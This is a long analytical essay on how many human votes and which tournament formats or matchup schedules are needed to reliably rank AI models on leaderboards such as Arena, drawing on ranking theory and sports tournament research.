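On a leaderboard, most of a model's votes come from battles with many different opponents. If those opponents are evenly matched with it and their strengths are known exactly, each vote contributes p(1 − p) = 1/4 of a unit of statistical information about the model's log-strength α. The standard error of α is one over the square root of the total information, or 2/√n. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of 3.92/√n used earlier to check Arena's scale, and multiplying again by 173.7 converts it to rating points:

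95% margin = ±681/√n

Arena's entry requirement of 1,000 votes therefore corresponds to about ±22 points. We can also compare the formula's results with the margins IT之家 listed for September.

| Model | Votes | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-fable-5.1-max | 2,906 | ±12.6 | ±11 |
| gemini-3.8-flash-high | 5,125 | ±9.5 | ±9 |
| qwen3.8-max | 13,346 | ±5.9 | ±6 |
| claude-fable-5 | 27,189 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
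| claude-opus-4-7-high | 60,103 | ±2.8 | ±4 |
| claude-opus-4-6-high | 72,099 | ±2.5 | ±4 |

The formula's margins are too wide for models with few votes and too narrow for models with many. Ties probably explain the first error, as noted earlier. The second suggests that part of the published margin doesn't shrink as a model collects votes. Squaring 85% of the formula's margin, adding the square of a fixed 3 points, and taking the square root reproduces ten of the thirteen text margins in IT之家's list and comes within a point of the other three. If that pattern holds, collecting more votes for claude-opus-4-6-high alone would never bring its margin much below ±3.

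The fixed part could come from errors in the opponents' estimated strengths, which carry over into the model's own score. It could also come from uncertainty about the anchor that sets the fit's scale, which affects every score equally. This shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the published margins may exaggerate the doubt about which of two models is ahead.

Other causes widen the margin by the same percentage however many votes there are. Reweighting votes to correct for an uneven schedule, as Chiang and colleagues do, loses some information. If half the votes count three times as much as the other half, the result is only as precise as one from 80% as many equally weighted votes.

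Each vote also adds less precision in a lopsided matchup, because p(1 − p) falls as p moves away from one half. Against opponents 100 points weaker, the margin of error is 4% wider than against equal opponents. At 400 points it is 74% wider, and the model needs three times as many votes for the same precision. On the September web-development table, gpt-6-astra-max led with 1797 ±24 from 1,199 votes, where the formula gives ±20. Opponents about 225 points weaker would be enough to explain the difference, and most of that table's leading models were between 100 and 175 points behind it.

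To compare two models by their scores, the operator needs the margin of error on the difference between them. If the errors in the two scores are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For the September leaders, √(5² + 4²) is 6.4, so claude-fable-5's lead was 2 ± 6.4 points. To detect a 2-point gap with 80% power this way, each model would need about 474,000 votes against opponents of known strength, or nearly 950,000 in total. About 237,000 direct votes between the two would be enough, because each one measures the difference itself.

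### From one rival to hundreds

The best model ranks first only if it finishes ahead of every rival, so each additional rival adds another chance of error. Suppose the best model is compared directly with each of ten rivals, all 10 points weaker, and the operator wants a 95% chance that it finishes ahead of them all. A 0.5% chance of error against each rival is low enough, because the chance of at least one error is then at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

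| Rivals 10 points behind | Votes against each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,270 | 3,270 |
| 10 | 8,010 | 80,100 |
| 100 | 13,100 | 1,310,000 |

The number of votes needed against each rival grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rivals, but the total grows much faster because each rival requires a separate set of votes.

Ruling out distant rivals takes relatively few votes. If the scores in Arena's September top ten were the true strengths, separating the leader from each of the other nine at 80% power would take about 427,000 direct votes, more than half of them for the runner-up, which was 2 points behind. In Arena's table of 22 November, the runner-up was 7 points behind, and separating the leader from each of the next fourteen models would take only 43,000. The true requirements are probably higher, because a model that ranks first often owes part of its lead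 to luck, and that lead tends to shrink.

Choosing each matchup from the results so far can save many votes, but separating the best model from a close rival still takes many. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes a lower bound that Ren and colleagues proved in 2020 for procedures of this kind. To find the best k models, the expected number of votes must grow at least in proportion to the sum of 1/Δ² over all the models, where Δ is a model's distance from the boundary between the top k and the rest. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, strengths within a limited range and an allowed error below 1%.

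Putting every model in the right order is even harder, because it requires separating neighbours with close scores. In the top fifteen of the November table, four pairs of neighbours are one point apart and three more are tied after rounding. Resolving the four one-point gaps alone would take about 3.8 million direct votes, nearly ninety times as many as separating the leader from every other model on the list.

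A schedule that treats all pairs equally uses most of its votes on models far from the top. Telling a leader from a runner-up 10 points behind by comparing their scores takes about 19,000 votes for each model. Giving all 427 models that many takes 4 million votes in total, whereas 9,500 direct votes between the two would be enough. Even the 4 million would be enough only if opponents were always evenly matched.

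### Theorems for schedules fixed in advance

Statisticians have worked out how the total must grow when the operator fixes the schedule before seeing any votes. Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, study m models whose votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The operator first draws a random set of pairs, including each possible pair with the same probability, and then collects the same number of independent votes on every pair drawn. Chen and Suh proved that their procedure finds the top K models, with a probability that approaches 1 as m grows, if

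total votes ≥ c × m log m / Δ²

Here c is a constant that the theorem does not specify, and the logarithm is natural. Δ is the difference in strength between models K and K + 1, divided by the strength of the best model. To find only the best model, Δ is 1 − w₂/w₁, where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the best and second-best models. A 10-point lead gives Δ = 0.056 and a 2-point lead gives 0.011, so the smaller lead needs about 24 times as many votes.

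The theorem also requires that the ratio of the strongest model's strength to the weakest's stay within a fixed limit as m grows. The schedule must include at least a constant times (log m)/m of all possible pairs, because with fewer, some model will probably have no opponent. For 427 models, (log m)/m of the 90,951 possible pairs is about 1,290, or about six opponents per model.

Chen and Suh also proved that if the total falls below a smaller constant times the same expression, then for any method, some set of strengths makes it fail with at least a chosen probability. So no method can avoid the m log m or the 1/Δ² factor under this kind of schedule.

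Chen and Suh's two-stage procedure gets rough scores from a Markov chain, then refines each one with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) proved in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* that the Markov chain alone, or a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty on extreme scores, needs the fewest comparisons possible, up to a constant factor. A leaderboard that already uses such a fit can therefore reduce the votes it needs by at most a constant factor if it changes its scoring method. That factor can still matter. In Chen and Suh's simulations with 100 items, the two-stage procedure had smaller errors than the Markov chain alone, especially when there were few comparisons.

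These theorems are a poor guide to the actual number of votes needed. In the converse, the constant is a quarter of the fourth power of the ratio of the weakest model's strength to the strongest's. If the strongest model is ten times as strong as the weakest, a range of 400 points, the constant is 1/40,000. For 427 models and a 10-point lead, the proven minimum is then fewer than 25 votes, which is too few to include every model in a comparison.

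Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, give explicit constants and don't need the Bradley-Terry model at all. Their method counts each model's wins. "Best" means the highest average win rate, and Δ is the gap in that rate between model k and model k + 1. Each pair gets r opportunities for a vote, and each opportunity produces one with probability p, the same for every pair. Counting wins finds the right top k, except with probability at most 1/m¹⁴, if

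Δ ≥ 8 × √(log m / (m p r))

The condition requires about 32 m log m / Δ² votes in total. The paper also proves that if the constant 8 in the gap condition is replaced with 1/7, any method will fail at least one time in seven for some set of win rates with that gap.

With 427 models and a gap of 1.44 percentage points, the difference 10 rating points make against evenly matched opponents, the guarantee needs about 400 million votes. The converse rules out a guarantee only with fewer than about 127,000 votes. Arena's 9.2 million votes lie between these figures, so neither result determines whether they are enough. The figures are far apart partly because the guarantee is stricter than any leaderboard needs. It limits the chance of failure to 1/m¹⁴, which is less than one in 10³⁶ for 427 models.

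Counting wins has a practical advantage when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Shah and Wainwright found that Chen and Suh's two-stage procedure performed poorly on such data and was several orders of magnitude slower than counting. But raw win counts are misleading on a schedule as uneven as Arena's.

The Bradley-Terry theorems now depend less on even schedules. Fang and colleagues describe newer results that bound the errors for any fixed schedule in terms of how well it connects the models. Confidence intervals took longer to justify. A 2023 proof by Liu and colleagues covered very sparse random schedules but required at least (m log m)² votes on every pair compared, where m is the number of models. For 427 models, that is 6.7 million votes per pair. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result the same year that required fewer votes per pair. Most of this work still assumes that the choice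 of pairs doesn't depend on the models' strengths, but Arena deliberately shows leading models more often.

Chen and Suh's formula also shows that a complete ranking needs far more votes than finding the leader. The formula's gaps between neighbouring models add up to at most 1, so with m models the smallest gap is at most 1/(m − 1). Even if the models are equally spaced, the number of votes needed grows as m³ log m. For 427 models, that is almost 570 times the votes needed to find a leader that is 10 points ahead, if the constants are the same.

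### How quickly a ranking settles

Subsampling gives a more direct answer for a particular set of models. The operator draws small samples from a large collection of comparisons and checks how closely their rankings match the ranking from the full collection. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, did this with nine models that detect toxic comments, from the public Jigsaw competition. On each comment, the model whose output was closer to the correct label won, without any human votes.

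They drew the same number of comparisons for every pair, from 10 to 1,000 in steps of 10, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking each time. At each step they ran 100 trials and averaged the number of changes from a ranking based on 100,000 comparisons per pair. They chose 12 m log m comparisons per pair for m models, or about 237 for nine models, as enough for stable results with little computation. They report a similar pattern for eight sentiment classifiers and six text generators.

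By the formulas above, 237 comparisons on one pair can detect a gap of about 64 points. The pooled fit can detect a gap of about 30, because it also uses indirect evidence from the seven other models. Models closer than that would often swap ranks if the comparisons were repeated. In the published strengths for the models' raw outputs, two of the nine are roughly 2 points apart. Samples of 237 per pair would put these two in the wrong order about 40% of the time, and samples of 1,000 per pair would do so about a third of the time.

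A stable ranking can also have the wrong model in first place. In the same results, XGBoost leads by about 80 points, so its first place would settle quickly and more comparisons would only confirm it. Yet it labelled only 75.4% of comments correctly, the lowest accuracy of the nine models. Levtsov and Ustalov explain that XGBoost gave only outputs of 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it matched the label exactly and beat models that were right but less confident.

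Levtsov and Ustalov's rule shouldn't be applied to a large leaderboard. For 427 models, it would require about 31,000 comparisons per pair, or 2.8 billion in total. They adapted the rule from work by Maystre and Grossglauser, but used m log m for the number of comparisons per pair, while the original work used it for the total. In Chen and Suh's theorem, the votes needed per pair fall as models are added, because each model has more opponents providing indirect evidence.

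### The smallest gap worth detecting

Any number of votes leaves some gaps too small to detect, so an operator should start planning from the smallest gap that would matter to someone. In Arena's November table for software and IT services, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by one point, with 3,086,586 votes across all models. A lead of that size means that voters prefer one model 501 times in 1,000. Confirming it would take about 950,000 votes directly comparing the two models, nearly a third of the category's total.

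Price can help set the smallest gap worth detecting. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon on the overall table means it should win about 510 of every 1,000 votes between them. Carbon's median cost per task was $0.05, compared with $0.03 for Argon. Many buyers would take the cheaper model even if they were certain of the lead, so for them a 7-point gap isn't worth detecting. For a general leaderboard, 10 points seems a sensible minimum, since few users would notice a smaller gap. A company that sends millions of requests a day to one model might reasonably choose a smaller minimum.

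Declaring a tie below that threshold also takes evidence. IT之家 treats any two scores within the margin of error as tied, and Arena shows ties through the rank spread. Under either approach, a new model with few votes can look tied with a much better one because its interval is wide. With enough votes, both would separate two models that differ by a single point.

A better rule uses the interval for the difference between two models and a threshold fixed in advance, say 10 points. If the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, the operator declares a tie. An interval from 1 to 8 therefore counts as a tie, because the lead is real but too small to matter. If the interval lies entirely above zero and reaches beyond 10, the first model is better. Any other result is undecided and needs more votes.

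In the September table, claude-fable-5's lead over claude-opus-4-6-high could be anywhere from about −4 to +8 points, so the two are tied for practical purposes. The comparison between claude-fable-5 and claude-fable-5.1-max is undecided, because claude-fable-5's estimated 3-point lead could be as low as −9 or as high as +15. If two models are exactly equal, the operator needs about 12,700 direct votes for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 10 points of each other, which is a third more than it takes to detect a 10-point gap.

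If one model is tied in this sense with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third may still not be tied. Taking the November scores at face value, the leader is 7 points ahead of the second model, which is 8 points ahead of the third. Each neighbouring pair is within 10 points, but the leader is 15 points ahead of the third. A list of models "tied for first" should therefore include only those within 10 points of the leader.

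## Choosing a tournament format

The number of votes needed to find the best model also depends on which models are compared with each other. Sports have standard tournament formats for deciding who plays whom. An operator can use any of these formats with AI models by treating a set number of votes between two models as a match. The model with more votes wins the match.

- In a knockout, the loser of each match goes out and the winners play on until one competitor is left.
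- In double elimination, a competitor goes out after two losses. Those with one loss play in a second bracket, and its winner meets the unbeaten competitor in the final. If the unbeaten competitor loses, the two play again.
- In a round robin, every competitor plays every other.
- In a Swiss tournament, nobody goes out. Each round pairs competitors with similar records who haven't met yet, and whoever has the most wins after a fixed number of rounds comes first.
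- In a group stage followed by a knockout, as at the football World Cup, competitors play small round robins and the top finishers in each group enter a knockout.

Every knockout match removes one competitor, so n competitors need n − 1 matches. A round robin needs n(n − 1)/2. A Swiss tournament usually lasts about log₂ n rounds, with n/2 matches in each.

| Format | Matches for 8 competitors | Matches for 32 |
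|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 31 |
| Swiss | 12 | 80 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 62 or 63 |
| Groups of four, then a knockout for the top two | 15 | 63 |
| Round robin | 28 | 496 |

A format's efficacy is the chance that the strongest competitor wins. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024), a review of operational research on sport, uses the term more broadly for how well a format recovers the whole ranking. It calls the chance that the best competitor wins "effectivity".

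### What the research on sport found

Researchers usually measure a format's efficacy by simulation. They assume a strength for each competitor, simulate the tournament many times and count how often the strongest one wins. Devriesere and colleagues list six studies that simulated or calculated the strongest competitor's chance of winning, and the single knockout came last in five of them. The formats that came first included round robins, double elimination and knockouts with best-of-three matches.

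A round robin of eight has four times as many matches as a knockout, so it should do better. For an operator with a fixed budget, it is more useful to compare formats with the same number of matches. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022) set out to do this in *The efficacy of tournament designs*. They simulated tournaments of 32 players under six sets of winning chances, a million times each. In three of the sets, each place separating two players in the true ranking added 1, 5 or 10 percentage points to the stronger player's chance of winning. The other three used Elo ratings from 2017 chess, football and tennis competitions. The simulations had no draws, fixed strengths and no cycles.

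When the formats played equal numbers of matches, the Swiss system recovered the full ranking best. With 80 matches each, it misplaced fewer pairs of players than the knockout did in 56% of runs with the chess ratings, and in 94% of runs where each place was worth 10 points. The knockout and a form of double elimination picked the winner about as well as the Swiss system, as measured by the winner's average true rank, which is related to efficacy but not the same. Playing three games instead of one in every knockout match reduced misplaced pairs by less than 8%, so Sziklai and colleagues concluded that repeating a matchup is wasteful.

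That conclusion depends on the goal being a full ranking. The knockout had 80 matches because eliminated players kept playing for the lower places. Finding only the winner takes 31 matches, or 93 games at three per match. Someone who cares only about first place could therefore play far more games per match for the same total.

Adding a short playoff to a long season can also make the strongest team less likely to win. Devriesere and colleagues describe a study of the Czech ice hockey league, where every team plays every other twice before a knockout decides the title. Adding the knockout lowered the strongest team's average chance of winning the title from 48% to 39%. An operator who follows a group stage with a knockout can avoid much of this loss by adding the group-stage votes to those from the final.

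### Eight models and 700 votes

The best tournament format for AI models differs from the best one for football because an operator can collect 101 votes on a pair of models in an afternoon, far more than the number of matches two clubs can play against each other in a season.

In a knockout between eight models with one vote per match, the best model has to win three votes in a row. If the other seven are equally good and it wins 60% of votes against each of them (a lead of about 70 rating points), it wins the knockout 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. Picking a model at random would find the best one 12.5% of the time.

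With 101 votes per match, the best model needs 51 to win. It gets 60.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so it wins a match about 97.9% of the time and all three matches about 94% of the time. The knockout's seven matches take 707 votes in total.

A round robin with 25 votes per pair takes 700 votes. The best model wins 105 of its 175 votes on average, and each rival wins 85. The difference between the best model's total and a given rival's has a standard deviation of 9.9, so that rival finishes ahead about 2% of the time. With seven rivals, whose totals are correlated, the normal approximation gives the best model about a 90% chance of coming first if ties for first place are broken at random.

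| Format | Matches | Votes per match | Chance that the best model comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 101 | 94% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 47 | 92% |
| Round robin, by total votes | 28 | 25 | 90% |
| Swiss, three rounds, by matches won | 12 | 59 | 83% |

The knockout performs better because it stops using votes on models that have lost. If the best model keeps winning, it takes part in 303 of the knockout's 707 votes, compared with 175 of the round robin's 700. The other 525 round-robin votes compare two of the seven weaker models with each other.

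The Swiss result is poor compared with Sziklai and colleagues' findings because the tournament spends votes on matches that don't decide first place. With eight competitors and three rounds, exactly one finishes unbeaten, by the same route as a knockout winner. The other five matches settle lower places, which leaves fewer votes for the matches that decide first. Ranking the models by total votes instead of matches won would make the Swiss tournament perform about as well as the round robin.

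The knockout's advantage grows with the number of models. With 64 models and the same 60% win rate, a knockout with 101 votes per match takes 6,363 votes and finds the best model 88% of the time. A round robin with three votes per pair takes 6,048 votes and finds it about 66% of the time.

No format makes up for too few votes. If the best of the eight models leads by 10 points instead of 70, it wins the 707-vote knockout 23% of the time and finishes first in the round robin about 21% of the time. Raising its chance of winning the knockout back to 94% would take roughly 5,100 votes per match, or 36,000 in total.

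### The draw and seeding

The knockout figures above don't depend on who meets whom, because all the rivals are equal. In general the draw matters, and Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Random Knockout Tournaments*, prove limits on how much harm a random one can do. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to whole matches, with strengths v₁ to vₙ for the n players. Player 1, the strongest, then wins the tournament with a probability of at least

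v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

In the eight-model example with one vote per match, the best model has a strength of 1.5 and the others have 1. The bound is therefore 1.5/8.5, or 17.6%, while the true probability is 21.6%. With 101 votes per match, the best model's odds of winning a match are about 46 to 1, so the bound rises to 87% and the true probability to 94%.

Adler and colleagues also compare ways of arranging the rounds. When one player is stronger than the rest and the rest are equal, a balanced knockout gives that player the best chance of winning. If the number of players isn't a power of two, the first round has just enough matches to reduce the field to one, and every remaining player plays in each later round. With ten models, for example, the first round has two matches and leaves eight models. The worst arrangement plays one match per round, between two randomly drawn players. For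 the eight models, this lowers the best model's chance of winning from 21.6% to 20.4% with single votes, and from 94% to 93% with 101 votes per match. Adler and colleagues conjecture that these are also the best and worst arrangements when all the strengths differ.

Seeding uses earlier results to arrange the draw so that strong competitors don't meet early. The standard bracket for eight pairs seeds 1 and 8 and seeds 4 and 5 in one half, and seeds 2 and 7 and seeds 3 and 6 in the other. Seeding often helps the second-best competitor more than the best. Suppose the best of four models beats the second best 60% of the time, and both beat the other two 90% of the time. The best model wins the tournament 54% of the time if the top two meet in the first round, and 57% of the time if they start in opposite halves. The second-best model's chance of reaching the final rises from 40% to 90%.

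Sziklai and colleagues found that seeding improved accuracy by up to 10% when the organiser knew the true order. When they gave the seeds realistic errors, based on 900 performances in chess tournaments, the gain was at most 3%.

Some brackets protect the favourite much more than others. According to Devriesere and colleagues, the 16-player bracket that gives the strongest player the best chance of winning puts the seven weakest players in the same half of the draw as that player. This suits an organiser who already knows who is strongest, but an evaluation is meant to find that out. If the operator guesses wrong, the bracket gives the wrong model the easy path. A random draw or the standard bracket is safer, and collecting more votes per match reduces the effect of either on who wins.

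### Where elimination costs more than it saves

A knockout eliminates a model after one loss, with no rematch to check for an upset. With 101 votes per match and a 10-point Elo lead, the better model loses 39% of its matches, and the operator would see nothing unusual in the result. Algorithms that drop a model only once the votes rule it out at a chosen error rate avoid this problem, but they can't fix the length of each match in advance.

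A knockout also implies a particular definition of "best". With enough votes per match, a model that would beat every other model head to head (a Condorcet winner) wins under any draw, even if another model has a higher average win rate. A round robin ranked by total votes ranks the model with the higher average first. If three models form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the draw decides which model wins the knockout, because the model that sits out the first match always beats the winner of that match.

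A knockout doesn't reliably rank the models below the winner. In a random draw of eight, the second-best model starts in the same half as the best 43% of the time, and then they can't both reach the final. A buyer whose first choice turns out to be too expensive or unavailable therefore can't assume that the losing finalist is the second-best model.

A knockout also can't place a model released after the final. One shortcut is to let each new model challenge the current champion, which produces a bracket that Devriesere and colleagues call a "caterpillar". This format favours late entrants, because an early champion has to keep defending its title, so the order in which companies release their models would affect which one ranks first. If the best of the eight models enters first, it must win seven matches in a row, which it does 86% of the time with 101 votes per match. If it enters last,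 it needs only one win and has a 98% chance.

Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2022), in *Merging Knockout and Round-Robin Tournaments*, propose a compromise that removes roughly the same number of players each round instead of half the field. Each round eliminates the lowest-ranked of the players who just lost, so one early loss rarely eliminates a strong player. In their example, the field shrinks from 134 players to 122, 110, 98 and eventually two.

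A knockout with long matches suits a company choosing one model from a fixed shortlist. A public leaderboard has to rank every model and keep adding new ones, so it needs something closer to a round robin.

### Tournaments between AI models

The best-known knockout between AI models was the August 2025 chess exhibition that opened Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against each other. OpenAI's o3 won it by beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and, in the final, Grok 4, each by 4–0 (Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*). The official ranking came from a separate round robin. Google had promised more than a hundred games per pair (*Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*), but Chessdom reported 40 or more (*AI models chess rating list published*).

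Both formats put o3 first and Grok 4 second. This was an easy test, because o3's round-robin rating was 1686 and Grok 4's was 1395. On the usual rating scale, a 291-point lead means an expected score of 84% per game, so the stronger model would win even a four-game match about nine times in ten.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses round robins for its analysis and brackets for the public. In the chess round robin, each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1,325 points and Gemini 3 Flash Preview second with 1,297, but their order is uncertain because about 400 games per model leaves a margin of error of around ±34 points, even when opponents are evenly matched. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also played 40 games against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 1,203 points behind and had almost no chance of winning any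 of them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list the fixed number of games per pair as a limitation and want future versions to devote more games to close matchups.

Their poker results show how much the format can matter below first place. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and every deal appeared twice with the seats and cards swapped, which removes much of the luck. GPT-5.2 won the most chips and had a winning record against all nine opponents, so a knockout with long enough matches would also have put it first. Grok 4 came third in chips but had a winning record against only three opponents. Much of its total came from large wins over weak models, and it would probably have gone out early in a knockout. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

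Evaluators who use language models as judges have often chosen Swiss tournaments to reduce the number of comparisons. *Auto-Arena* (2024) ran one for nine models, with about four opponents each, and set the starting order by their scores on the MMLU exam. *PsychePass* (2026) used four Swiss rounds to rank models on their skill as therapists. The results were highly consistent with those of a full round robin, at about half the cost.

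Swiss pairing saves a much smaller share of matches when there are few models. *DR-Arena* (2026) used four rounds of it to compare six research agents, which are systems that search the web and write reports. Six agents make only 15 pairs, and four rounds without repeats cover 12 of them, so a full round robin would have needed a quarter more matches.

*HumorRank* (2026) tested how far it could reduce the number of comparisons. It ranked nine models on their jokes, with two language models as alternative judges, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the judges' rankings agreed. Tau is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

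| Schedule | Pairs compared per prompt | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 36 | 0.889 |
| Longer Swiss | 12 | 0.861 |
| Shorter Swiss | 8 | 0.806 |

An agreement of 0.889 means the two judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs the same way. GPT-5 came first under every schedule with both judges, so the extra comparisons affected only lower places. If the top models had been closer, the shorter schedules might not have been enough to rank the best one first.

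Some tournaments rank answers instead of models. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, have a language model judge answers in knockout rounds, because judging each answer separately doesn't show it how the answers compare overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, used tournaments to train a model on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, a language model compared them in pairs, and the final ranking determined how strongly training reinforced each answer. They tried five tournament formats and measured how often the model trained with each one beat a fixed baseline.

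| Format | Comparisons per prompt | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Every answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |

The seeded knockout used half of its comparisons for seeding. It compared each answer with a reference answer, which the model wrote with randomness turned off, and set the bracket from the results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random draw lets good answers eliminate each other early, and that seeding largely prevents this. But the test had only 250 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and most of the differences in the table could be noise. The training also used every place in the ranking, so the result is weak evidence about which format best finds the single top answer.

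Tournaments can also place a new model in an existing ranking. Xu and colleagues designed a method for this that needs fewer matches than a full round robin. It combines Swiss pairing with binary search, which finds a position by repeatedly halving the range of possible places. In a table of 427 models, pure binary search would need about nine opponents. However, one wrong early result can send the new model to the wrong half of the table, so the first few matches need plenty of votes.

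Arena's format is most like sport's incomplete round robin, though it doesn't exactly match any of these formats. In an incomplete round robin, each competitor plays only some of the others, as in football's Champions League since 2024. Devriesere and colleagues knew of no study of that format's efficacy, so we can't use research on sport to estimate how often a schedule like Arena's ranks the best model first.

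## Setting a schedule of matchups in advance

In an incomplete round robin like Arena's, many pairs of models have few or no votes, so the Bradley-Terry fit compares them through other models. How well this works depends on the comparison graph, in which each model is a point and a line joins any two models that have been compared. The more votes a pair has, the more weight its line has.

### Two groups joined by one pair

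If no chain of matchups connects two groups of models, nobody can compare scores across the groups. Adding the same number of points, say 100, to every model in one group doesn't change the prediction for any pair that met, so the new scores fit the votes equally well.

Even a schedule that connects all the models may not produce a unique fit. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957. The fit has a unique finite solution only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If one group won every vote between the groups, for example, the likelihood would keep rising as the fitted gap between them widened.

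When few votes compare models from two different groups, the order of the groups remains uncertain, even if each group has won some of those votes. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another, and all six models are about equally strong. Each pair within a group has 1,000 votes, but the only votes between the groups are 100 between C and D. The 95% margin of error on the difference between A and B is ±18 points, while the margin between A and F is ±73.

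Han and colleagues describe such errors by treating the graph as an electrical network. Each pair is a resistor, and n votes between equal models give it a resistance of 4/n. Resistances along a chain add up, and alternative routes lower the total. The "effective resistance" between two models is approximately the variance of the estimated difference in their log-strengths. It is 0.0027 from A to C, 0.04 from C to D, and 0.0027 from D to F, so the link between the groups accounts for 88% of the variance between A and F.

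Collecting ten times as many votes within each group would reduce the margin of error on the gap between A and F only from ±73 to ±69. Spreading the original 6,100 votes evenly over all 15 pairs would reduce it to ±19, while the margin within groups would rise only from ±18 to ±19. If F is really 30 points better than A, the schedule with the thin link puts them in the wrong order 21% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the even schedule. The thin link also makes the ranking depend on one matchup, so if C does unusually well against D in particular, C's whole group moves up.

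When models retire from a leaderboard, few comparisons may link older models to newer ones. A new model is never compared with a retired one, so the only evidence about that pair comes through models that were active alongside both. This is a good reason to keep old votes. Arena uses battles with retired models in its calculation even after those models leave the table, and has included these battles in its vote totals since August 2025.

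An uneven schedule is less of a problem if every pair has a reasonable chance of meeting. Han and colleagues proved that, as the number of models m grows, the errors in all score differences shrink to zero if each pair's chance of selection stays well above (log m)²/m. Above that minimum, the schedule can favour some pairs over others by any amount. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the range of strengths stays bounded.

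### The information in one vote

As noted earlier, a vote adds less precision in a lopsided matchup. Let p be A's chance of beating B. If A's lead in log-strength rises by a small amount δ, then p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. The variance of a single vote is also p(1 − p). Statistical information is the square of the change per unit of δ, divided by the variance, which comes to

[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

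| Lead in points | Chance of winning | Information per vote | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.230 | 92% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.183 | 73% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.083 | 33% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 4% |

Opponents don't need to be closely matched. A 100-point gap reduces the information from a vote by only 8%, but a 400-point gap reduces it by two thirds. The matchups also have to involve the right models, because a vote between two equal models at the bottom of the table provides the full 0.25 but barely helps determine which model should be first.

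### Three schedules at equal cost

An operator might have 9,000 votes to allocate among ten models. Two leaders are 10 points apart, and the other eight models are about 400 points behind them and roughly equal to each other. The operator could compare every pair equally often, compare the two leaders more often than other pairs, or compare every model with a fixed baseline, an eleventh model that isn't a candidate.

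| Schedule | Margin between the leaders | Chance that the better leader comes first | Margin between two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally | ±32 | 73% | ±23 |
| Half the votes on the leaders, the rest spread equally | ±10 | 98% | ±33 |
| Baseline as strong as the leaders | ±32 | 73% | ±56 |
| Baseline as strong as the weaker models | ±56 | 64% | ±32 |

Collecting extra votes on the leading models is by far the best way to find the winner, though it makes the ranking below them somewhat less accurate. The operator has to know roughly which models lead, but a wrong guess does limited damage when half the votes are spread over all pairs. If the extra votes had gone to two of the weaker models by mistake, the better leader would still have come first 67% of the time.

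Favouring neighbours throughout the table is less useful. Suppose all ten models are nearly equal, and the 9,000 votes go only to neighbours in the expected order, with 1,000 votes per pair. The margin between neighbours is ±22, the same as if the votes were spread evenly at 200 per pair, because the even schedule's indirect evidence makes up for its fewer direct votes. The margin between the top and bottom models is ±65 when only neighbours are matched, but ±22 under the even schedule. Matching close rivals therefore helps only when it avoids lopsided matchups or takes votes away from models that aren't in contention.

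*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, for a fixed number of votes, the total squared error of a chain grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of models. When every model is compared with a single baseline, the error grows only with the square, which is the best possible rate. If there are too few votes to cover every pair, the paper recommends a sparse but well-connected schedule, in which each model meets a few opponents and no group is nearly cut off from the rest.

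### The cost of a baseline

A baseline's growth rate is as good as any, but it still needs more votes. Suppose A, B and the baseline are equally strong. With n direct votes between A and B, the variance of the estimated difference in log-strength is 4/n. If the same n votes go through the baseline, each model gets n/2 of them, so the variance of its difference from the baseline is 8/n. The difference between A and B combines both errors:

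8/n + 8/n = 16/n

This is four times the variance of the direct comparison, so the baseline design needs four times as many votes for the same precision. Splitting the votes between two comparisons doubles the variance, and adding the two errors together doubles it again. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* derives the same ratio for medical treatments that trials have compared only with a common alternative.

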